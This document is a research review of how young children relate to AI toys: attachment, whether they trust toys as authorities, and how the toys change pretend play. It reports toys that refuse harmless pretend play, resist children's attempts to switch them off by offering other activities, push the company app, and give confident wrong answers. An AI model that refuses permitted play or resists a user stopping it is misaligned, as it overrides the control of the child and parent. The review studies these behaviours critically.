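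One practitioner described the danger as a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". This objection is to deceiving the child, and would apply even if the child were happy. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* says the charity that commissioned the research wants regulators to limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children. An MIT professor quoted in Collins (2026), *‘This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go’*, wants AI toys to stop saying "I love you". Common Sense Media accuses manufacturers of deliberately designing toys to create emotional attachment.

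Practitioners' view deserves weight because they know a great deal about three-year-olds, but it is still a judgement about what might happen. A nursery worker has seen hundreds of children make friends, but has probably met very few who have lived with an AI toy.

Goodacre also offers a milder explanation, that the hugs and kisses may simply reflect children's vivid imaginations. When the project began, she said in the University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage, development and play* that children are "incredible at finding ways to play" in almost any situation. If so, a child who kisses Gabbo is treating it like her other toys, and the chatbot inside makes little difference. Both of Goodacre's explanations could be right, for different children or for the same child on different days.

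Other researchers see some value in the bond. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or device that can't return it, like a child's feelings for somebody on television. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *AI Knocking* (2024) notes that such relationships can blur fantasy and reality but have also been shown to help children learn. It cites Ying Xu's work as an example, in which children aged 4 to 8 could answer a television character's questions and hear the character respond. If children learn more from a character they are fond of, they would learn less from a toy they couldn't grow fond of. The toy wouldn't have to call itself a friend, since children grow fond of television characters who don't know their names.

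In a post about research on its toys, Curio accepts that design choices matter more for a conversational toy than for one that sits on a shelf. It advises parents to watch how their child uses the toy and to have an honest conversation if something feels off. This relies on parents to notice problems, and they may not be in the room when one arises.

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who has written a book on raising children alongside AI, argues in NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) that young children's brains are primed to learn from social interaction, and that a machine that converses can trigger this learning in a way that television can't. She thinks this makes AI both a promising tutor and a risky companion, since a child could come to rely on it in place of people. Spichak reports that Suskind has also compared AI toys to the social robots that children read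 with. Children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a robot, but she says they still have to learn to read in front of humans. Similarly, a shy four-year-old might practise on Gabbo and then find it easier to ask another child to play, or might be content to play only with Gabbo.

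## Do children treat the toy as an authority?

Calling a toy an authority could mean that children believe it, that they obey it, or that they accept its right to scold them. A teacher can have all three kinds of authority, and can tell a class that whales are mammals, tell it to line up, and tell off whoever pushes in. Children believe an encyclopedia even though it can't give them orders, and a babysitter can send them to bed without being a source of facts.

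A child can treat a toy as an authority in one way but not in others. Lena, the invented seven-year-old, might believe whatever her talking rocket says about Saturn and still laugh if it told her to tidy her room. Researchers have studied belief far more than obedience or scolding, and most of their studies used robots.

### Choosing whom to believe

Psychologists usually study belief with what they call a selective-trust experiment. In the classic version, which *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes, both informants (sources of information) are people. With a robot it goes roughly like this:

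1. The child watches a person and a robot name familiar objects. One is always right. The other is always wrong, and might call a cup a ball.
2. The experimenter brings out an object the child has never seen, and may ask which of the two the child would like to ask about it.
3. The person and the robot give the object different made-up names.
4. The experimenter asks the child for the object's name.

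Both names are made up, so the child can choose between them only by judging the informants. When both informants are people, children from about age 4 reliably favour the one who was right earlier.

In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues had children choose between an accurate robot and an inaccurate person. Canadian children aged 3 and 5 joined a video call and watched a young woman sitting beside NAO, a small humanoid robot. According to Concordia University's account, *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), NAO named everything correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. The robot and the woman then gave different names, such as "mido" and "toma", to things like the top of a turkey baster.

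The three-year-olds accepted the robot's names and the woman's about equally. The five-year-olds were much more likely to accept the robot's names than the woman's, although they knew it was a machine. Asked what was inside the robot, they chose gears over organs, while the three-year-olds chose either. New groups of children gave similar results when Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, replaced NAO, so the finding is more likely to hold for a plush rocket, which doesn't look human either.

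But the woman made obvious mistakes, such as calling a car a book, so a five-year-old who preferred the robot was showing good sense. She might well go back to believing the grown-up if both were usually right, as parents and toys mostly are. Stower, Kappas and Sommer included that case when they showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos in which only the person, only the robot, or both named things correctly. Children mostly followed whichever had been right, and when both had been right they leaned towards the robot. They also tended to think that a person who got names wrong was doing it on purpose, but they didn't tend to think this of a robot. Children may therefore hold mistakes against a toy less than they would against a person.

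Younger children seem to favour people over robots more than older children do. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, showed each of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 a single informant, either a person or a robot. The younger ones accepted new names from an inaccurate person more readily than from an inaccurate robot. Li suggests, in Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, that as children get older they rely more on how accurate an informant has been. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change with age when the informants gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person, while five-year-olds sided with whichever was accurate. This is mildly reassuring about the youngest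 children Curio sells to, provided a person is there to disagree with the toy.

Trust in robots doesn't steadily increase with age. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged 4 to 7 play a word-guessing game with a person or a robot. The partner gave a run of right answers, then a run of wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children did, and less than adults did in a matching experiment. They became even more sceptical when their partner made errors.

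Other children are a more natural comparison for a toy that calls itself a friend. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that children aged 4 to 6 preferred asking a voice assistant about science to asking another child, and were more inclined to believe its explanations. This held even for circular explanations, which only restate what they are meant to explain ("it rains because water falls from the sky" would be one). So a child might treat a toy as a playmate and still believe it over her other playmates. However, another five-year-old probably knows little about science, so this comparison is a weak test of whether children treat the assistant as an authority.

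It is less clear whether children need to see a mind in a machine before they believe it. The Psychologist describes research in which young children trusted an accurate humanoid robot much as they would a person. When the information came from plain machines, children noticed which one was accurate but did not consistently believe it. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Cozmo, unless children saw more of a mind in the small truck-like robot than adults would. In *The Minds That Matter*, children saw pictures of robots and were told that some had mental capacities. They rated those robots as better sources of information than a robot without any. Grem talks about its friends and the beaches where it would love to swim, which could lead children to see a mind in it and be more willing to believe what it says about dinosaurs.

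Nobody seems to have run a selective-trust experiment with an AI toy. At home, the toy is often the only informant, and it usually makes mistakes on subjects the child knows little about, so she has no record of its accuracy to judge it by. Some older children build one by testing the toy themselves, which is similar to the first step of a selective-trust experiment. The boys with the Curio toy gave it increasingly hard sums, and the ToyTalk children asked about things that never happened in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*.

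### The dragon that paid attention

Children can also prefer one robot to another when neither has made a mistake. In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues introduced 17 preschoolers aged 3 to 5 to two furry dragon robots, one green and one yellow. Hidden operators controlled both. One robot looked at whoever was speaking, while the other looked at the child when the robot itself was speaking and in random directions the rest of the time. The researchers varied which colour of robot behaved in which way.

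Each robot dragon told the child about its favourite animal. Later the experimenter produced a strange toy animal, said she didn't know its name, and suggested asking one of the robots. Fourteen of the 17 children chose the attentive one. The robots then gave different names ("capy" and "poba"). Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's answer, three accepted the other's, and three gave no answer or insisted on their own name for it. The preference for the attentive robot's answer narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so the evidence that children preferred to ask that robot is stronger than the evidence that they believed it over the other.

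The children didn't like the attentive robot any more than the other. They gave the two almost exactly the same number of stickers, and most wanted to play with both again "a lot". This suggests that a child's affection for a toy and her trust in what it tells her can vary separately, so she might love a toy bear but never ask it for information.

Because a plush toy can't turn its head towards a child, it can show that it is listening only by answering promptly and to the point. Curio's toys often failed to do this. If timing and relevance matter as much as gaze, a toy that talks over a child may lose some credibility with her. Breazeal and colleagues didn't test this, and their robots followed a script.

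The children had confidence in the robots but remembered only some of what they heard from them. Most could point to each dragon robot's favourite animal and recall at least one fact about it, but none could recall the animals' made-up names, which each robot had said only a couple of times.

### Twenty robot studies, averaged

These experiments are small, so it makes sense to pool them. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 52 results from 20 studies. The researchers distinguished social trust, such as whether a child would tell the robot a secret, from competency trust, which is whether the child thinks the robot is capable and reliable. Competency trust is the kind relevant to authority, but it mixes two kinds of authority because the researchers counted following a robot's instructions together with accepting its answers.

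Researchers examined whether children trust a robot more or less when it looks or behaves more like a person. When they analysed both kinds of trust together, children's competency trust was lower for more human-like robots by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary). When they analysed competency trust alone, the estimate was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. Because the direction changed with the method of analysis, the result is weak evidence either way, and the researchers call it tentative.

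The main problem is that the studies are small. A typical one had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated average for competency trust. A study comparing two separate groups would need 558 children in each to raise that chance to 80%. One analysis suggested that children trust a robot more after it makes an error, but this finding rests on three results and did not hold up when the researchers analysed the two kinds of trust together.

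Most of the studies used humanoid robots, usually NAO, and the researchers finished their search in January 2020, before LLM toys existed. The analysis therefore can't show whether a more human manner makes children believe a toy more.

### Wrong answers that look right

The dragons had operators and scripts, but an LLM can produce a fluent wrong answer on almost any subject, and nobody checks the answer before the child hears it. Children already ask such systems for facts. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which about half of parents of 3- to 12-year-olds said their child had used generative AI, for purposes that included finding information or advice.

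Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, gave a guessing game to 26 middle-school girls from two science and technology programmes at a US university. The girls saw screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to five questions and marked each reply as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the replies were wrong. The girls marked these as correct 59% of the time, even though the researchers had already told them that ChatGPT could be biased.

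| ChatGPT's wrong reply | ScienceStars girls who thought it correct | CompuJam girls who thought it correct |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication, with working | 36% | 67% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs | 79% | 67% |

The girls' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Some trusted the Google Docs reply because it had numbered steps, and some trusted the list of papers because it gave dates. One thought the multiplication was probably right because calculators had been able to do such sums for years. The working also persuaded some girls, but it let others check the answer. In ScienceStars a few began doing the sum themselves, their neighbours copied them, and most of the group caught the mistake, whereas very few girls in CompuJam tried the sum.

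The 59% comes from only three wrong replies, so it doesn't measure how often children believe AI in general. The researchers chose two of the replies as common examples from the news, and current models make such errors much less often. The girls were also older than most children who play with AI toys, and they did not talk with the chatbot.

Children might trust a toy more or less than a screenshot. A toy has no numbered steps or neat layout to impress them, and a plush rocket doesn't look like a calculator. Logan, who found it weird that a stuffie knew 12 times 12, might have been less ready than the CompuJam girls to assume that it could do long multiplication. But a spoken answer leaves no written working for a sceptical friend to check.

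According to earlier research summarised in *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children are more likely to overtrust generative AI on unfamiliar subjects. Most subjects are unfamiliar to a four-year-old. The same research links much of the problem to how the AI presents its information.

How confident an answer sounds probably matters a good deal to young children. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 4- and 5-year-olds preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the confident person had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, children increasingly sided with the hesitant one as they got older. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot when it expressed uncertainty. Toys could express uncertainty too, but children may not want them to, since none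 of the ToyTalk toys ended up with confidence set to low.

Children may also trust a toy more because it is friendly. In *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022), children who discussed their trust in Alexa mostly mentioned its competence and predictability, which are sensible reasons. The paper also cites earlier research in which children who found an agent friendlier trusted it more. The dragon experiment gives some reason to doubt that liking a machine is enough to make children believe it. Still, companies put much more effort into making AI toys friendly than into making them accurate, so it would be worth testing whether friendliness affects how much children believe an AI toy.

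Solyst and colleagues also found that trust can fall quickly. Once the girls had seen and discussed the wrong answers, they began to question what ChatGPT could do, but an adult had to point out the errors. A parent can do the same with a toy if they hear what it says.

The only direct evidence from AI toys is a few remarks by children who played with Curio's toys. Logan believed Grem when it said it couldn't draw, and wrote that down as a fact. Joon was delighted to catch a toy getting arithmetic wrong. Children could reasonably trust what a toy says about itself and doubt what it says about everything else, but two boys are too few to show whether children usually do this.

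### Three robots and an eye test

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted an experiment from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. The task was easy, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, the real participants went along with them about a third of the time.

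Vollmer and colleagues replaced Asch's helpers with three NAO robots. They tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a school near Plymouth, England, and told them the experiment was an eye test. Twenty-one children took the test alone. The other 22 sat at a table with the robots, which answered first and occasionally turned to look at the child. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the robots all gave the same wrong answer.

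On the 12 rounds when the robots were wrong, children with the robots made more mistakes than children on their own, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Careless mistakes would have matched about half the time, because there were two wrong lines to choose from. On the other six rounds, when the robots were right, children with the robots did no worse than children on their own, so the robots weren't just distracting them.

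Adults behaved differently. The researchers tested 60: 20 alone, 20 beside three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 beside the robots. The three people led adults into mistakes, and 83% of the wrong answers in that group matched the answers those people gave. The robots had no detectable effect on the adults' answers.

This is good evidence that robots can sway children's public answers, but weaker evidence that children obey them, since no robot told a child to do anything. Asch's experiment is about the discomfort of disagreeing with a group, and Vollmer and colleagues call their finding peer pressure. They also point out that the children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the test and treated the robots as proper participants, rather than to the robots. The study didn't test children alongside other children, so it couldn't show whether three robots sway a child as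 much as three classmates would.

An AI toy at home is usually the only one there, and a plush toy can't stare at the child. In Asch's experiments, conformity dropped sharply when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest. If the same is true of toys, a brother who says "that's wrong" might be enough to stop a child from going along with the toy. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI toy.

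The closest example to a child obeying an AI toy is a five-year-old who searched the house for a charger because Gremmy, the family's AI stuffed toy, had asked for it. But fetching something for Gremmy doesn't mean the child saw it as an authority, since people also fetch things for babies.

A more ambiguous case comes from the Curio sessions, where Dangol and colleagues gave children unfinished comic strips. In one strip, a toy had forgotten a child's friends and asked for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. Sofia wrote, "ok good point but would I really need to pay $4.99 a month?" She accepted the toy's reason but questioned the price. Elsewhere, Elias and Owen gave up trying to interrupt Grok and let it tell them a joke, as it kept offering to do things like that. The toy had some power over them because it wouldn't stop talking, but this was hardly authority.

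### The same robot as classmate or teacher

Researchers can also study authority by keeping the robot the same and changing its role. In 2015, Cristina Zaga and colleagues had ten pairs of children aged 6 to 9 solve tangram puzzles with a NAO robot that behaved either as a fellow player or as a tutor. With the fellow player, children paid attention for longer and solved the puzzles faster and better.

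Huili Chen, Hae Won Park and Cynthia Breazeal ran a larger experiment in 2020, in which 59 children aged 5 to 7 played a word-learning game with a robot. The robot taught some children, learned from others, and switched between the two roles with a third group. The teaching robot helped with vocabulary, while children's faces showed slightly more emotion when they taught the robot. The robot that switched roles did best overall.

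Both experiments are about attention and learning, so they don't show whether a child is more likely to believe a mistake, or follow an instruction she dislikes, when it comes from a tutor rather than a playmate. Stower and colleagues found too few studies that varied a robot's role to pool their results. The one they cite, with 40 Portuguese children aged 6 to 8, measured how much the children disclosed.

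Curio already sells two toys that would suit such an experiment, Grem and Grok. They converse equally well, so any difference in how readily children believed them would have to come from the character, the voice or the look. Dangol and colleagues used both toys, but they don't compare how much children trusted each one.

### Who puts whom in timeout?

Dangol and colleagues list authority among the roles children tried to give the toys. If authority means a right to scold, their evidence is weak, because the main examples, "get mad" and asking permission before a question, are both ambiguous.

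In nearly everything else in the paper, the child is in charge. Some children applied clear ideas about discipline to the toy. Elias and Owen told Grok, "Stop. You're arrested." Joon drew Grok in water and explained that it was in timeout because it "did not listen". Ivy, finishing a comic in which a toy gave away a child's secret, thought the toy should apologise.

In one comic, a toy calls a child a cry baby. In Sofia's ending, she confronts the toy and, when that doesn't work, asks her sister to step in. This is only a drawing, and an insult isn't the same as a telling-off, but Sofia didn't accept what the toy said and looked to a person for help.

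On the published examples, "subordinate" would describe the children's behaviour better than "authority" does. A child who cheers when the toy gets confused has not accepted it as an expert. "Authority" is easier to defend if Dangol and colleagues mean only that children tried the toy out in that role, not that they accepted it. "Get mad" could be such a trial, and so could the sums, if children wanted to know whether to believe the toy.

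Even so, the study can't show that children would reject a toy's right to scold them, because the toys never tried to. Several adults were also in the room, so nobody needed a toy to keep order. Taken literally, Gabbo's "friendly reminder" to Charlotte about the guidelines was a reprimand, but she probably didn't understand it as one.

Dangol and colleagues ask whether toys should set boundaries or show discomfort when children are unkind to them. Researchers could use a toy that says "I don't like that, please stop" to find out whether children stop, argue or laugh, and whether five-year-olds respond differently from ten-year-olds.

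## How does a child's view of the toy change play?

A child playing alone with a silent teddy bear decides whether it is hungry, what it says and when it wants to stop playing. An AI toy says things she didn't choose, so how much of the game she still controls depends on what it says, and probably also on what she thinks it is. She can overrule a toy she sees as a baby or give orders to one she sees as a machine, but she has to negotiate with one she sees as a friend.

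### Whose game is it?

Franz and Linn, in *AI Under 6*, argue that children need the control a silent teddy bear gives them. The bear does only what the child wants it to do, so she can use it to try out a role or work through a problem. They think a toy that adds its own conversation leaves much less room for this. Franz works for the advocacy group Fairplay and Linn founded it, so neither is neutral about AI toys. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule of thumb.

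The Curio toys at the University of Washington fairly often interrupted play by steering children back to stories, games and the company's app. When Elias and Owen asked for music, the toy told them to "use the Curio mobile app", and in another group Joon and Malik said it was "advertising". Dangol and colleagues criticise such toys for behaving like activity managers when children want a flexible play partner.

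However, a play partner who contributes ideas can take a game further than a child would alone. A sister also suggests ideas, and often spoils games by doing so, but few people think that having a sister narrows a child's imagination.

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US parents of children aged 4 to 15. The parents imagined that AI could open up role play to all children, or help a parent join in. Children need different kinds of help with role play. Some run out of ideas, while others invent a world easily but are too shy to bring another child into it, or can't yet explain who is playing the doctor. But the parents also worried that children would lose imagination, and the features that worried them, such as the AI's ability to play a character, were the same ones they thought useful.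 They were responding to a description and two storyboards, so their hopes and fears are not based on watching a child play with such a toy.

A little evidence comes from older technology. Oh and colleagues cite an observational study of 32 children aged 3 to 7, in which sounds and images helped children give objects new meanings and agree on a pretend scenario. The same features sometimes made their quarrels worse.

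The AI toy's effect on play depends largely on what it replaces. A child who talks to Grok instead of making up both halves of a conversation with a bear invents less of the play herself, but she invents more than she would watching television. None of these researchers measured which activity the toy replaces.

It is also uncertain how much a narrower game would harm a child. A meta-analysis of 34 studies, cited by Oh and colleagues, found that pretend play is associated with better social skills, and the link was stronger for the quality of play than for the amount. But the psychologist Angeline Lillard and her colleagues have questioned whether pretend play causes these benefits. This evidence is too weak to support Franz and Linn's claim that child-driven play is "crucial".

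### The present that Gabbo couldn't open

The Cambridge study is the best source on pretend play with an AI toy because its 14 children were aged 3 to 5, an age when children spend much of the day pretending. Evie, a three-year-old, wanted to put the toy, Gabbo, to bed, but it answered that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun, according to Restin. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject, the University of Cambridge reports. Children also asked it to pretend to be asleep or to hold a cushion, and it said it couldn't, according to Wired's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026).

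The preprint about these sessions, *A super-duper awesome pet*, draws on theories that treat social play as intersubjective, meaning that the players build and maintain a shared understanding of what is going on. Pretend play depends heavily on this understanding because nothing in the room shows what the game is. Fantasia, Moncalli and Bello (2024), in *Shared Construction of Social Pretend Play Sequences at the Kindergarten*, study how children build and maintain it with each other.

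Suppose one child holds out her empty hands and says "here's your present". Her friend has to see that this is a game, accept that there is a present, and then add something, perhaps by shaking the box and guessing that it contains a dinosaur. From that guess, the first child can tell that they have both understood the same thing, and she can add to the game by saying that the dinosaur bites.

On this account, Gabbo's answer nearly worked. "I can't open the present" implies that there is a present, so a child could have continued the game by opening it for the toy. Changing the subject disrupted the game more because it dropped the present, the one thing the child and the toy had both mentioned.

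The effect of the bedtime reply on the game depends on what Evie took Gabbo to be. If she saw it as her baby, it was being naughty and she could insist. Many real toddlers say they are not tired, and a child playing mother might enjoy the argument. If she saw it as a playmate she was asking to join a game, it had turned her down.

LLMs can usually pretend very well in writing, and most chatbots would unwrap an imaginary present if asked. Gabbo's refusals therefore probably came from its instructions, perhaps ones meant to stop it from claiming a body. According to Wired, Goodacre wants toys to have what she calls "relational integrity", which means making clear that they are computers, are not alive and have no feelings. A toy that says it doesn't sleep meets that standard but spoils the game. Adults can avoid this conflict by using tone to show that they are pretending, as when a father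 gives an exaggerated yawn and pretends to fall asleep on the carpet.

Curio told Wired that it is still working on the toy's limits in imaginative play, among other things. The children met Gabbo in spring 2025, and a toy with a newer model might do much better. But better imaginative play has its own dangers. Kitty Hamilton of the British campaign group Set@16 fears that a toy could invite a child to fly out of a window with it.

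One pretend game did work, the spaceship race. Gabbo said "Three", Charlotte said "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" Restin credits Charlotte with drawing the toy into the race. Goodacre told Wired that the toy had started the scenario, and she suspects that this is why it worked. She said that children playing together negotiate and sometimes argue about what happens next, and she wondered whether here the toy simply decides. If she is right, a child could enjoy a game she did very little to invent. But a countdown is among the easiest pretend games because both players know what comes next, so it might have worked just as well if Charlotte had started it.

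### When a parent joins in

Goodacre told Wired that children of this age mostly don't want to play by themselves, and those in the study brought their parents into the game. Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's, and Goodacre says it was "virtually impossible" for a child to bring a parent into three-way turn-taking with the toy.

In Wired's account, a parent told a child "You're sad", and the toy answered cheerily, as if the remark were meant for it. This may be the exchange with Joshua, although in the University of Cambridge's account the child himself said he was sad. In either version, the toy's cheerful answer interrupted a moment when a parent might have comforted the child.

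With three players, shared understanding also requires knowing who is talking to whom. When a mother says "maybe Gabbo would like some tea", she is making a suggestion to her daughter, and another child in Gabbo's place would wait for the daughter to offer the cup. A toy that treats every sentence as addressed to it will answer the mother, so the daughter loses her turn and the game may end. A parent is also best placed to repair a game, for example by explaining that "he's only *saying* he's not sleepy", so a toy that interferes with the parent makes its other failures harder to fix.

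Timing caused problems even with two players. Gabbo's microphone was off while it spoke, and the toy interrupted children if they paused for a second. Wired reports that this broke up a counting game. Pretend play depends on quick corrections, such as "no, you're the baby", and Gabbo missed any made while it was talking. Some of the children didn't mind and carried on.

The Cambridge team recommends that parents play alongside the child and keep the toy in shared rooms. This is sensible for safety, but it puts the toy in the situation it handles worst, with more than one person present. Gibson told Dezeen that designers should ask how a child would play with the toy together with a parent or sibling. With Gabbo in 2025, they would mostly have had to take turns.

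### "Go to sleep"

The children at the University of Washington were older, 6 to 11, and more inclined to complain. The adults had told them that saying "go to sleep" would switch the toy off. Elias tried "Go to bed", then asked whether it could go to bed "for like two seconds", but the toy kept offering him things to do. "Nothing," he said. "I just want you to go to sleep right now." That sentence contained the correct phrase, but the toy didn't stop until an adult helped, and Elias complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The toy may have been unable to detect speech while it was talking, or may have needed the phrase by itself.

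Curio's command for switching off the toy, "go to sleep", is also one of the most common lines in pretend play, so a child who says it while tucking a blanket round the toy might switch it off by accident. If she says "bedtime" instead, the toy may reply that it isn't tired, and she can't tell whether it has refused a command or declined to play along.

Being unable to stop the toy is worse than getting the wrong song, since children normally join and leave a game as they like. Dangol and colleagues want toys to treat stopping as the child's legitimate choice. But in tests by U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Miko 3 responded to attempts to switch it off by suggesting another activity, and Grok gave a similar answer to "I want to leave", according to Wired. The Cambridge children didn't run into this.

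Play also broke down when the toy reset and dropped the current activity. When Nina asked Grem for a story and told it to continue, it either stayed silent or asked, "What would you like to do today?" A reset like that erases everything the players have agreed on, and it gave Nina no clue whether the toy had heard her. She shook it, asked "Are you awake now?" and requested the story again, then concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

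When Nina, Sofia and Ivy wanted music, Nina shook the toy until it clicked on, held it to her face and asked it twice to play a song. Ivy asked for "a jamming song". Nina then banged on the toy's head and told it to wake up. It eventually played a song that none of them liked and didn't stop, so they repeated "go to sleep", louder each time, with more shaking and banging.

A Curio toy turns on when shaken, so banging the plush toy was a reasonable next thing for the three girls to try, although an observer who came in at that point would have seen only the hitting.

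Joon was more polite at first, asking whether Gabbo could play a different song, but then he said "stop" several times, followed by "go to sleep". Dangol and colleagues interpret such changes as attempts to regain control. Joon might also have stopped seeing the toy as somebody he could ask and started seeing it as something he had to operate. Or he may just have been using the short commands that often work better than polite requests on a smart speaker. He and Malik compared the toy unfavourably with Alexa, which they said interrupts less. When an adult asked about an Alexa with a stuffed animal attached, Joon said that would be "fine", so he apparently objected to the interruptions rather than to a plush toy that talks.

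### "Is that what an evil person would say?"

Then the children got ruder. They called the toys "ugly" and "dumb", and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean or sending it to the dump. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Joon said repeatedly that he wanted to "kill" Grok, which once misheard this as "killing rocks" and responded with unrelated information.

Logan announced that his toy was evil and asked it whether this was true. The toy said no, it was fun. "Is that what an evil person would say?" he asked. "You got me there," said the toy. Dangol and colleagues classify this as adversarial play, their term for play in which children provoke, insult or punish the toy. Logan's questioning seems much milder than threatening to kill the toy.

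Dangol and colleagues attribute the escalation to the toys always being nice. A child who calls a friend ugly may get hit, end up playing alone or see the friend cry, and she learns from that. The toys responded with affirmation or an apology, so the children discovered that meanness had few consequences and went further. The researchers worry that young children could conclude that any way of treating others is acceptable.

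Elias fits this account well. The toy agreed that he was smarter, he called it fake, and the teasing continued. But a silent teddy never objects either, and children don't usually insult one for long. A lack of consequences may explain why nothing stopped the children, but not why they wanted to be unkind.

Frustration is one obvious reason children insult these toys. Joon said he had punished Grok in his drawing because it "did not work" and "did not listen". He didn't mention that it put up with everything. The University of Washington's own summary of the research also links the insults to the toys' failure to respond well. A toy that listens properly but is just as sweet-natured could help test this. Children should insult it much less if frustration is the cause, but about as much if the cause is a lack of consequences.

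Showing off probably contributed too. Every child played in front of a webcam and at least one adult, and usually one or two other children. When Elias and Owen teased the toy about having chocolate on its face, they laughed at its answer, and making a friend laugh is a pleasant consequence of teasing. No child in the study spent the session alone with a toy, so it can't show whether they would have teased the toy without an audience.

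Or children may treat all toys this way. They crash cars, drown dolls and bury plastic soldiers in the garden. Dangol and colleagues themselves cite developmental research that describes breaking toys, reversing who has power and pretending to be aggressive as normal ways of exploring limits. By that standard, a plan to throw a plush rocket in the ocean would be normal play.

The most likely explanation is a combination of these: the toys annoyed the children, the insults got laughs, and nothing the toys said discouraged anyone. The constant friendliness is what Curio could most easily change, so it is useful for designers to consider, but the study did not include a less friendly toy for comparison. A toy that objected might also have made things worse, since getting a reaction can be the whole point of teasing.

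Research on robots in public places supports that last possibility. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues watched children mistreat a humanoid robot, physically and verbally, in a Japanese shopping mall. According to Dangol and colleagues' summary of the study, they found that the mistreatment often began as a test of how the robot would respond. The team interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had mistreated the robot, and most thought of it as more like a person than a machine. So seeing a device as humanlike doesn't guarantee kindness, and may be part of what makes provoking it interesting. Children also have more ways to provoke a robot that moves around a mall than a plush toy, because they can block its path and see what it does. The robot doesn't belong to anyone they know, whereas a child who hits her AI toy at home risks breaking something of her own.

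### Did the opinion come before the insult?

Neither the Cambridge study nor the Washington one varied how children saw the toy, for example by telling half of them that Gabbo was a new friend and the other half that it was a computer program. The claim that seeing the toy as a baby, a friend or a machine changed how they played is therefore an inference, though often a plausible one. Evie may have put Gabbo to bed because she thought of it as a baby, or she may put all sorts of objects to bed.

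The recordings offer better evidence for the reverse, that play changes a child's view of the toy. After Grem ignored her several times, Nina decided that it didn't work. Elias called his toy fake straight after it flattered him. But the researchers didn't ask the children for their opinions beforehand, so a child who sounded disillusioned might have been sceptical from the start.

The children in Xiao and colleagues' ToyTalk study mostly corrected their toys when the toys made mistakes. Perhaps children are more patient with a character they have made themselves. But seven-year-olds may also avoid writing that a toy is ugly when a teacher is standing behind them.

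### Seven unfinished comics

The Washington children also completed comics in an activity called "What Happens Next?" The researchers wrote seven short scenarios about an AI toy, used GPT-5 to turn them into comic panels, and tested them with two children aged 10 and 12. Each comic stopped at an uncertain moment. In one, the toy started copying the child's phrases. In another, a toy was damaged, and after the repair its voice came from a different plush body. Each child finished at least three comics alone by drawing the ending, writing it or telling it to an adult.

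These are the endings that Dangol and colleagues describe in most detail.

| What the toy does | Who finished the comic | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a child's secret to the family | Elias | He angrily confronts the toy, then puts it in the trash |
| Reveals a child's secret to the family | Ivy | She says it should apologise, leaves it alone in the playroom and decides to tell it no more secrets |
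| Tells a familiar story differently | Ivy | She keeps asking until it tells the right one, about a robot sailing across the Milky Way |
| Tells a familiar story differently | Joon | He throws it in the ocean and labels it "bad quality" |
| Forgets the child's friends and asks for $4.99 a month to remember more | Sofia | She accepts its excuse, that school was a long time ago, but questions the price |
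| Calls the child a cry baby | Sofia | She confronts it, then asks her sister for help, and the toy overhears |

The endings differ a lot, even for the same comic. Ivy treated the muddled story as something she could fix by trying again, while Joon wanted to get rid of the toy. Dangol and colleagues see two patterns, repair and abandonment. Ivy did some of each, depending on what the toy had done. She was patient when it forgot things but much less so when it revealed a secret, as most people would be with a friend.

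The task encouraged some of this drama. All seven scenarios were about a toy going wrong or behaving strangely, so children had little chance to draw themselves enjoying one. Throwing the toy in the trash also makes a more dramatic last panel than shrugging. The drawings are more useful for understanding the children's reasons than for predicting what they would do at home.

Those reasons suggest that the children saw the toy in more than one way. Ivy's demand for an apology makes sense only if she thought the toy could have kept the secret and chose not to. Sofia argued about the subscription with the toy itself, and Dangol and colleagues take this to mean that she gave it some say over the price. She may have, but the comic included nobody else she could argue with. Joon, who had put Grok in timeout like a naughty child, also complained about it as a product, writing "Grok is overpriced"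 on the comic about the muddled story.

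## What makes children see the toy as more or less like a person?

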